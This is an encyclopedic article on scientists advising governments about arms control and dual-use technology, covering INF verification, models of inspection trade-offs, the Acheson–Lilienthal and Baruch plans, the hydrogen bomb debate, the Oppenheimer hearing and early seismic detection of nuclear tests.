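# Scientists advising governments on arms control and dual-use technology

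## What scientists are asked to do in arms control

Scientists have advised governments on how to limit weapons since 1944, when physicists in the American atomic bomb programme began to ask who would control the bomb after the war. Chemists, biologists and computer scientists later became advisers too, and the subjects now include nuclear tests, missile defence, chemical plants, laboratory viruses and artificial intelligence (AI). The influence of their advice has depended a good deal on whether anyone could measure compliance with the proposed rule and whether the technology belonged to the state or to private firms.

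In the mid-1980s the United States was negotiating with the Soviet Union to abolish all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites could easily miss them. Washington had earlier demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American plants. The two governments needed a way to recognise a banned missile without studying the permitted ones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the solution, a sensor at a single missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type while keeping the technical details of the others hidden. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. Its inspectors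 also had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that did this by comparing the neutrons coming from the warheads, an example used in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

### Basic terms

Arms control means agreed limits, between states that remain rivals, on developing, testing, possessing or using weapons. The rivals can have different aims. Some people have sought disarmament, others stability or an advantage over the opponent, and according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the successful agreements served more than one of these aims. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process. The states concerned had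 already abandoned the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The multilateral treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and against chemical and biological weapons remain in force in late 2026, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force.

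Dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. For example, even a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Detecting an event or object is a separate step from identifying it as a violation, though the two are easily confused. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main facilities of the Soviet space programme, but the programme shared its boosters and launch sites with the military, so finding a launch pad did not reveal what it was for. A State Department official made the same point about reactors in 1967, writing that outsiders could often locate a nuclear facility but that what went on inside was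 "usually impossible to determine without inspection". A monitoring system's detection threshold, the smallest violation it finds with a stated probability, therefore concerns only detection. Verifiability is a broader measure of how far the parties can check compliance with a given rule at a cost and degree of intrusion they accept.

### The tasks

Scientists estimate what a weapon can do before any talk of limits begins. In 1954 the British physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime bomb project on moral grounds, began to study the fallout from nuclear tests. His calculations showed that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, describes how the press took up his findings and public anger grew. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete end to testing, and 2,000 American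 scientists signed it within two weeks.

Governments also ask scientists whether they could accept a limit and whether they could check that others comply with it. In 1995 JASON, a group of mostly physicists that advises the American government, reviewed the technical details of a complete ban on nuclear tests. It found no reason for the United States to stay out, provided that the treaty let a country withdraw when its supreme national interest required a test.

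Designing the monitoring is the most hands-on part of the work. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, then disagreed for years over whether to measure tests from far away with seismometers or with a cable in a shaft close to the explosion. A few Soviet and American physicists proposed that each country hold a test while teams from both measured it both ways. The governments did so in 1988 and ratified the treaty in 1990. Gronlund credits those physicists with the ratification, but she was active in the same movement. Relations between the two governments had also changed so much by 1990 that nobody can assign the credit with much confidence.

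Scientists occasionally negotiate in person, as Western and Soviet-bloc delegations did at the 1958 Conference of Experts on detecting nuclear tests. Because they represent governments, they find it harder to concede a technical point than they would in a seminar.

### Who appoints, who pays, who publishes

The same scientist can do this work in quite different institutions. An inside adviser works through an official body, usually with access to secret information. A track-two dialogue brings together influential private individuals from rival states, outside official negotiations. Gronlund counts the Pugwash Conferences, which Rotblat and Bertrand Russell founded in 1957, as the first modern track-two dialogue. In a mixed research institute, natural and social scientists work together permanently on the same security questions. One example is the Institute for Peace Research and Security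 Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), whose page on its research area *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* describes an interdisciplinary team that works closely with the German federal government and also writes for newspapers. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual bodies sometimes differ.

| Form | Example | Who appoints | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official committee | President's Science Advisory Committee (US, 1957–73) | The president | The government | The White House decides |
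| Contract group | JASON (US) | The group picks its own members | Government agencies, by contract | The agency that ordered the study decides |
| Legislative office | Office of Technology Assessment (US Congress, 1972–95) | A board of members of Congress names the director | Congress | The office, with the board's consent |
| Learned society | American Physical Society | The society picks a study panel | The society and outside grants | The society, after a security review if the panel saw secrets |
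| Track-two dialogue | Pugwash Conferences | The organisers invite | Foundations, donors, academies | The organisers; participants do not attribute remarks |
| Treaty advisory board | Scientific Advisory Board of the chemical weapons treaty's organisation | The director-general, from names that member states put forward | Member states | The organisation |
| Mixed research institute | IFSH | The institute | Public funds and project grants | The researchers, in their own names |

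Scientists who advise on arms control seldom have both access to secrets and freedom to publish. A committee that has read the intelligence cannot easily correct a minister in public, while an institute that can publish freely may be relying on old or incomplete data.

### The transparency problem

Arming is expensive, so two rivals should in principle prefer a deal that saves both of them money and leaves each about as strong as an arms race would have. Yet such deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could always open its territory so widely that cheating would show at once. States refuse because that openness would reveal more than whether they are cheating. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it harms the inspected side's security.

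They set this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches. The first state keeps its word, without any inspectors on its soil, if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, W is the cheat's expected payoff from a conflict once it has the new weapons, V is its payoff if the other side finds out and retaliates, and k is the cost of arming. The left-hand side is what the cheat puts at risk. S is the value the deal saves, out of which the watching state can reward compliance. The bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the arming succeeds and everyone sees the result (λ) or, if it has not yet succeeded, because the watcher notices anyway (with probability τ). The factor δ, a little below one, discounts the future.

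As an invented example, let δ be 0.95, λ 0.1, S 2 and k 0.1. The watcher then needs to notice about one attempt in six if the gain from cheating (W − V) is 6, and one in two if the gain is 12.

When satellites and spies cannot reach that level, inspectors have to make up the difference. This adds a second condition, because whatever they learn also improves the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond a certain level of openness, that state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal, and the inspected state knows this. So τ has a minimum set by the need for transparency and a maximum set by the need for security. If the minimum is above the maximum, no inspection scheme will work. If openness gave the watching state no military advantage, the model would always yield a deal, even with imperfect monitoring and even where cheating would bring a decisive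 weapon.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off between the world wars, in Iraq after 1991, and in the Cold War, including the INF talks. Between the wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted because foreigners would have seen how few stocks it had, what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq, the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could hardly examine one activity without learning about the other. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Saddam had reason to fear for his life. American officials read his obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

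These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the racing the trade-off caused. The technical design of a deal also matters only if both sides are open to one at all, a condition that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts first.

So scientists may not help by building a better instrument. Small satellites and AI could improve monitoring, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that the information which proves compliance may also give the other side a military advantage. The INF sensor was useful largely because it kept some information hidden. A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state complies would also avoid this problem, if everyone trusted it. In 1967 West German officials did not fully trust the International Atomic Energy Agency,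 because they worried that the Soviets would use its inspectors for industrial espionage.

### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the differences with two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether its civilian and military development follow the same path, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to inspect more closely. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When integration is high, inspectors will also see much that they were not looking for.

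The two authors sorted 24 weapon technologies by these properties, counting a technology again when its character changed, which gave 29 cases. Only two cases, long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970, were both easy to distinguish and narrow in use, and the superpowers reached agreements on both. Sixteen, including warships, aircraft and artillery, were easy to distinguish but widely used. States limited many of these, relying on their own intelligence or admitting inspectors only to certain ports or zones. Six were hard to distinguish but narrow in use, and the important example is nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. They learn little there about the country's other forces, which on this account is why states could accept inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

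In the other five cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones, the technology was in wide use and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. Space technology entered it in the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to dock with satellites, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, then struggled to find any way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

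The pattern is fairly convincing, but the best category contains only two cases. The dead zone contains one actual treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which is counted as support for the theory because its verification is so poor. That is defensible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove.

The two studies also differ on one case, although Vaynman worked on both. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 and then limited missiles without inspections in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. The Soviets had begun to put missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on their well-known open pads. A declassified American estimate from 1971 supports the second explanation, since it focuses on the physical differences between the rockets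 and not on better cameras. But satellites were still needed to see the silos, so both changes were probably necessary.

Vaynman and Volpe's prediction for AI is bleak. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the code, and they expect AI to be part of so many other systems that no state will let a rival look inside. They advise limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that states would then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities against objective standards, while nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will do harm. Vaynman and Volpe's forecast goes beyond their data, however, because their 24 technologies exclude anything that merely enables or improves other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Current proposals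 for verifying AI agreements mostly try to avoid the difficulty of inspecting AI systems by monitoring chips and computation, which are physical.

### Epistemic communities and honest brokers

Political scientists often explain how a technical idea comes to influence a government, or even two rival governments, through the concept of an epistemic community, a network of experts who carry shared beliefs and policy aims into several governments. In the standard definition, which Haas (1992) gave in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and policy, the members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. Leaders who do not understand a problem cannot work out where their interests lie, so they ask people who seem to know. If those experts then take posts in ministries and secretariats, their view of the problem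 persists after they leave. Haas adds that the distribution of power between states limits the experts' influence.

Nuclear arms control was one of the first cases. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American community of experts worked out the theory, that its ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and that the two governments built them into the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He describes the community as several factions with some common ground against shared opponents, and he writes of politicians selecting among ideas. If politicians select ideas, they may pick the experts who already agree with them, and a single successful case cannot rule this out. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had stuck to scientists and to single cases.

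By definition, then, the members of such a community have goals of their own. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. asked how open advisers should be about that. An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow the choice towards one option. An honest broker sets out the range of options, including those the adviser dislikes, and leaves the choice to people who hold office. The 29 scientists who wrote to President Obama in August 2015 in support of the nuclear agreement with Iran were openly advocates. The Federation of American Scientists places their letter in a seventy-year tradition.

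Other cases are less clear. Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment to inform members of both parties, which is a broker's job. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a report for the office on the lasers and other beam weapons that President Reagan hoped would stop Soviet missiles. But Gronlund treats that report as the first statement of the case against Reagan's programme.

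## Physicists and the international control of atomic energy, 1944–1954

Between 1944 and 1949, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, made four main attempts to change American policy. Only one, a plan for an international body to own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, became the basis of official policy, and the Soviet Union then rejected it.

### Bohr, Szilard and the Franck Report

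The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, how close the Americans were to a bomb. He expected an arms race with the Soviet Union and wanted to tell Stalin about the project while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies. *Not just Oppenheimer*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), quotes a memo Bohr wrote for President Roosevelt. In it, Bohr wrote that control would require great openness about industry and military preparations, and that states would agree to this only in return for a common guarantee of security. He suggested that scientists from different countries make the first unofficial contact.

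Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Churchill was hostile from the start. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with him and expected Churchill to come round. A month later the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and secretly agreed to tell nobody about the project, to keep developing the weapon after the war, and to put Bohr under surveillance. These details come from a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, as summarised by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*. Bohr was famous and had met both leaders privately, but he held no post from which he could follow up the meetings. His plan might not have achieved much anyway, since Stalin already knew about the project from his spies and had begun his own in 1943.

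In January 1944 Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first conceived the nuclear chain reaction, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the civilian director of the atomic bomb project. He argued that the world's uranium had to come under control, by force if necessary, and that the public was unlikely to support this until it had seen the bomb used in war. Lanouette (2009), in *Scientists and Politicians*, says a long conversation between Szilard and Bush that March prompted Bush and his colleague James Conant to propose control policies to Roosevelt. In September Bush and Conant predicted that the Anglo-American lead would last three or four years at most.

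Szilard's direct appeals were less successful. Roosevelt died before he could read the letter Szilard had drafted for Einstein to sign. President Truman referred Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who strongly favoured using the bomb. In July 1945, 155 project scientists signed Szilard's petition to Truman, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it back until after the bombing of Hiroshima.

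The Franck Report also came late. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The next day Arthur Compton, the director of the project's Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff. On 11 June the physicist James Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard, finished their reply, officially titled *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (Metallurgical Laboratory, 1945).

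Franck's group argued that the secret would last only a few years because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts, and that an arms race was certain unless an effective system of control came first. They wanted the United States to show the bomb to other nations on a barren island. They also argued from self-interest that if no agreement immediately followed the first demonstration, the race would get a "flying start" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011), and that in that case the country should delay the demonstration to lengthen its lead.

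Stimson's committee asked four senior physicists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, whether a demonstration could end the war. They replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to do so. Von Hippel objects that the question left out what the Soviet Union would learn from a surprise attack, which was the Franck group's main concern. The criticism is fair. Stalin gave his own bomb programme top priority after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The Franck group had judged the timing well, although nothing suggests that a demonstration would have made Stalin stop.

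### The Acheson–Lilienthal scheme

By January 1946 the American government had promised to seek international control of atomic energy but had no plan for it. Secretary of State Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group. Oppenheimer, the only physicist, supplied most of the ideas. The other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. For seven weeks the consultants had what they called "unlimited access" to the relevant facts.

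In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious proposal, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. They argued that because the same plant could make reactor fuel or bomb material, an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. He would also have to know the plant as well as its operators did. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters, and able scientists would not want the job. The inspected country would resent foreigners prying into its industry, and any remaining suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret programme.

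The consultants then looked for a way to make the task smaller. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. Whoever controlled uranium would therefore control the bomb. The consultants doubted that anyone would soon reproduce the fusion reactions that power the sun. The United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952, but it needed a fission bomb to ignite it, so their argument about uranium still held.

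The Acheson–Lilienthal Report defined an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon.

| Activity | Class | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (thorium to a lesser extent) | Dangerous | The international authority |
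| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The international authority |
| Making and separating plutonium | Dangerous | The international authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The international authority |
| Power reactors running on denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Nations and firms, under licence |
| Small research reactors running on denatured fuel | Safe | Nations and firms, under licence |
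| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Safe | Nations and firms |

The safe power reactors would have depended on fuel from the dangerous ones, which would also have generated electricity, so the authority would have owned about half of all nuclear power.

International ownership was meant to remove the need to judge intentions. If only an Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". Ownership would also help with staffing, because the people who designed reactors and surveyed ore would also look for violations, and they would keep up with the science. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might ask an international court to request access.

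A government could still seize the authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that a seizure would be an open sign of warlike intent and the other powers would have similar plants to respond with. The scheme was meant to give them time to react, perhaps a year. It would also have put bomb-making capacity in several countries that had none.

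"Denatured" material was supposed to lengthen that time. Denaturing means mixing the explosive with another isotope of the same element, which chemistry alone cannot remove. The consultants wrote that no known method could make an effective bomb from the mixture without first removing the added isotope, which would be a major undertaking. They warned that this might change, but many readers concluded that scientists had found a way to make nuclear fuel harmless.

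Within two weeks Groves called together twelve project scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct the impression, and the government published their statement as the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that denaturing did not always prevent a weapon and in some cases only made it much less effective. Building separation plants and processing enough material would take one to three years, but a country that already had such plants might need only months. They blamed the misunderstanding on secrecy, which kept the technical facts from the public. Uranium diluted with enough uranium-238 cannot explode until someone enriches it again, but plutonium from ordinary power reactors can still be used in a bomb.

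### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Truman gave the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, and Baruch presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), follows the consultants closely on technical matters. But he loosened the ownership rule to "managerial control or ownership" and let the treatment of uranium deposits vary with local conditions.

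Baruch's main addition was fixed penalties for violations, which no great power could veto in the Security Council. The consultants had relied on warning and on a balance of plants among countries. Baruch reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for long debates. But punishing a great power would have meant war whether or not the Council voted for it, so the clause added very little security and gave the Soviet Union strong grounds to object.

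Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union five days later by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about the order, since the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls worked and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

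The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov in October 1946 that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and Molotov added inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal. Skobel'tsyn probably changed his government's public position, but there is no sign that he changed its aims. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant that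 the vote had no practical effect.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of international control overdetermined, and Soviet documents support that view. Baruch made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but the consultants' own version would probably have failed too. It gave the authority's geologists a standing right to return to any region, which would have exposed far more of Stalin's closed country than its uranium deposits.

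### The state monopoly

Congress also had to decide who would own the technology at home. Oppenheimer and other senior physicists urged it to pass the War Department's bill quickly. Younger scientists feared that the bill would put even university research under military secrecy. They opened a volunteer office in Washington, and by the end of 1945 the bill had stalled. Von Hippel counts this as a success, because Congress instead passed a law that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Lanouette is less positive, because the same law set up a military liaison committee that came to dominate weapons policy.

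The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and of nearly all the plants that produced it, which companies ran as contractors. The Act also defined "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information was secret from the start, no matter who had produced it, until the Commission released it. The United States thus adopted domestically much the same ownership rule that the consultants had proposed for the world. Zaidi and Dafoe list this state control among the main differences between atomic energy and AI, which is developed mostly by private firms.

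The Act drastically changed scientific advice. It set up a General Advisory Committee of nine presidential appointees who could see almost everything. An outside physicist could not find out how many bombs the country had, and there was no private owner who might have told him.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of 1949, the Commission asked this committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an urgent programme for a hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In late October the eight members present unanimously advised against it. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but objected that a bomb with no upper limit on its power was mainly a means of exterminating civilians.

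Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it. This pledge was the easiest to check of the limits that scientists proposed in these years. Fermi and Rabi argued that it needed no inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a foreign test.

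Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The committee had given its advice in secret, so it could not appeal to the public, and its moral argument went beyond the technical questions officials expected it to answer. Truman could also find eminent physicists who disagreed with the committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an essay on Robert Gilpin's 1962 book of that name, describes this as the first major split among the scientists. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence held that the arms race would go on until the two countries settled their political differences. Others hoped that restraint would prove American sincerity. Soviet physicists had been working on such a weapon since 1948, which counts against that hope. It counts less against the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, because the United States would have lost little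 if the Soviets had broken it with a test.

### Access and influence

Langosco quotes Burja and Lerangis's conclusion that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it, and that prestige, expertise and access are not enough. Mian, Prager and von Hippel likewise write in *Once More Into the Breach* (2021) that the physicists' wartime efforts all failed. Zaidi and Dafoe, by contrast, find that technical experts have considerable power to shape proposals and policy.

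The difference comes partly from the choice of cases. Bohr, Franck's group and the General Advisory Committee all tried to change the minds of leaders who had decided or were close to deciding. In early 1946, by contrast, the government did not know how to keep a promise it had made, and five consultants wrote most of its policy in seven weeks.

The claim that the consultants set the terms of later control is harder to support. The Federation of American Scientists traces the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, back to their ideas, and enrichment and plutonium separation still worry the agency's inspectors most. But the agency inspects plants that states own, an arrangement the consultants had called hopeless. Its record is imperfect but much better than they predicted.

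### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, although he was by then only a consultant. A three-man board heard witnesses for about four weeks the following spring. The charges dealt mostly with his prewar ties to Communist friends and relatives and with a false story he had told security officers in 1943, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands.

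The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before his contract was due to expire. It based its decision on his character and associations and denied that his opinions had counted against him, but few of his colleagues believed this. In 2022 the Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's powers, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

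Rabi told the board that if the government no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, it could stop consulting him. It had chosen a hearing instead, and other advisers could see that the government might years later use what they said in a closed committee as evidence about their loyalty. Under the 1946 Act, an adviser who lost his clearance also lost access to the facts he needed to keep arguing. Scientists who disagreed with the government after 1954 had good reason to keep a university post and to base their case on unclassified physics.

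## Scientists and the detection of nuclear tests, 1957–1996

Fermi and Rabi had argued in 1949 that existing instruments would probably detect a foreign hydrogen bomb test. By the late 1950s governments were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, including small underground ones, and their advisers had to tell them how small an explosion could be detected. The answer depended on seismology, a minor academic field. Seismologists knew a fair amount about earthquakes but almost nothing about underground nuclear explosions.

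### One underground explosion

On 19 September 1957 the United States fired a device called Rainier in a tunnel in Nevada, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). It was the first nuclear explosion to leave all its radioactive debris underground. The weapons laboratories wanted to test underground to avoid fallout and the weeks spent waiting for a favourable wind. But with no debris escaping, other countries could detect such a test only by its seismic waves.

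Two weeks later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November Eisenhower responded by creating the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), led by James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several of its members, above all the physicist Hans Bethe, opposed unlimited testing, so the president now heard views very different from those of Edward Teller and the Atomic Energy Commission.

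Early in 1958 Killian asked Bethe to chair a panel on whether the United States could monitor a test ban. In April the panel reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. It added that a ban would bring small risks and large political advantages, although none of the panel's members was a diplomat or political scientist. The National Security Council discussed the report for 45 minutes and spent about five of them on detection, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966).

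The panel based all its conclusions about underground tests on Rainier, for which the data were poor. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that nobody had detected the explosion more than 400 kilometres away. After seismologists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, because a station in Alaska had recorded a signal. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test-ban treaty), note that the Alaskan record for that day contains numerous other signals of about the same size. If the government had not announced the test beforehand, probably nobody in Alaska would have noticed it. Inspection on the ground looked no easier, since investigators who knew exactly where Rainier had gone off took more than two months to find radioactive material.

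### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political question, but agreed to technical talks in May 1958. The Soviet government regarded the talks as a formality before a treaty, whereas the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The US government chose its experts partly for their politics, although Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said they should treat detection "as a purely scientific technical matter". Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher mildly favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, counted as neutral. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The State Department sent only junior officials as advisers.

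The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal explosions in the lower atmosphere and the oceans. Underground explosions were much harder. The first seismic wave to reach a distant station is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through rock much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, the rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations should first move down. The experts accepted only this "first motion" test for telling explosions from earthquakes, and the Western scientists wanted a clear reading from at least five stations. That requirement largely determined how many stations a network needed.

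| Proposal | Stations | What it was said to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Existing seismic stations, Western estimate | Those already running | 5% of events of 1 kiloton and above, 50% from 5 kilotons, 90% from 20 kilotons |
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 posts, plus existing stations | Events from 1 kiloton, which the West disputed |
| American estimate | About 650 | 90% of events from 1 kiloton |
| British compromise | 160–170 land posts and ten ships | 90% of events from 5 kilotons, few at 1 kiloton |

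The Western scientists would not rely on existing stations run by the suspected country, because the staff could switch a few wires to reverse the recorded motion and make an explosion look like an earthquake. Two young American physicists worked out the figure of 650 posts, and Fedorov indicated that his government would never accept so many. The Western side then suggested designing the network to detect explosions of five kilotons instead of one. William Penney, head of the British delegation, proposed the network in the last row, with about ten seismometers at each land post.

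The Soviet scientists thought 130 posts would be enough to detect five-kiloton explosions, but they accepted Penney's figure shortly before the conference ended. This meant agreeing to between 15 and 20 posts on Soviet soil, each with 30 or more staff. After weeks of delay, they had also agreed that aircraft could collect debris over a country's territory, as long as the plane belonged to that country and carried foreign observers.

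Herbert Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that many Americans came to the talks suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. Yet the Soviet scientists kept pressing for a network that worked down to one kiloton, which would make little sense for a country planning to cheat. This led Scoville to predict that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught. It did so in August 1961, although it had clearly prepared the new tests in advance.

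The experts reported that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. Even with Penney's network, some events each year might still be explosions of five kilotons or more. The Soviet estimate was 20 such events a year, and the American estimate was 100. The West wanted inspectors to visit the site of every one, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case whether to send them, with a veto for each member.

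### New data and an old agreement

Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations the day after the conference ended, and they opened in Geneva on 31 October. That month the United States had carried out the Hardtack II test series, which included seven or eight underground explosions, depending on the source. Only two of them, Logan at five kilotons and Blanca at about twenty, produced seismic data good enough to judge Penney's network.

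In January 1959 the American delegation told Tsarapkin that the network would identify 90% of events only at yields of about 20 kilotons or more. First motion was harder to read than the experts had assumed, because the signal had to be three times as strong as the background noise rather than twice. Rainier's magnitude had also been overestimated. If an explosion of a given yield made a weaker signal than expected, many more earthquakes would resemble it.

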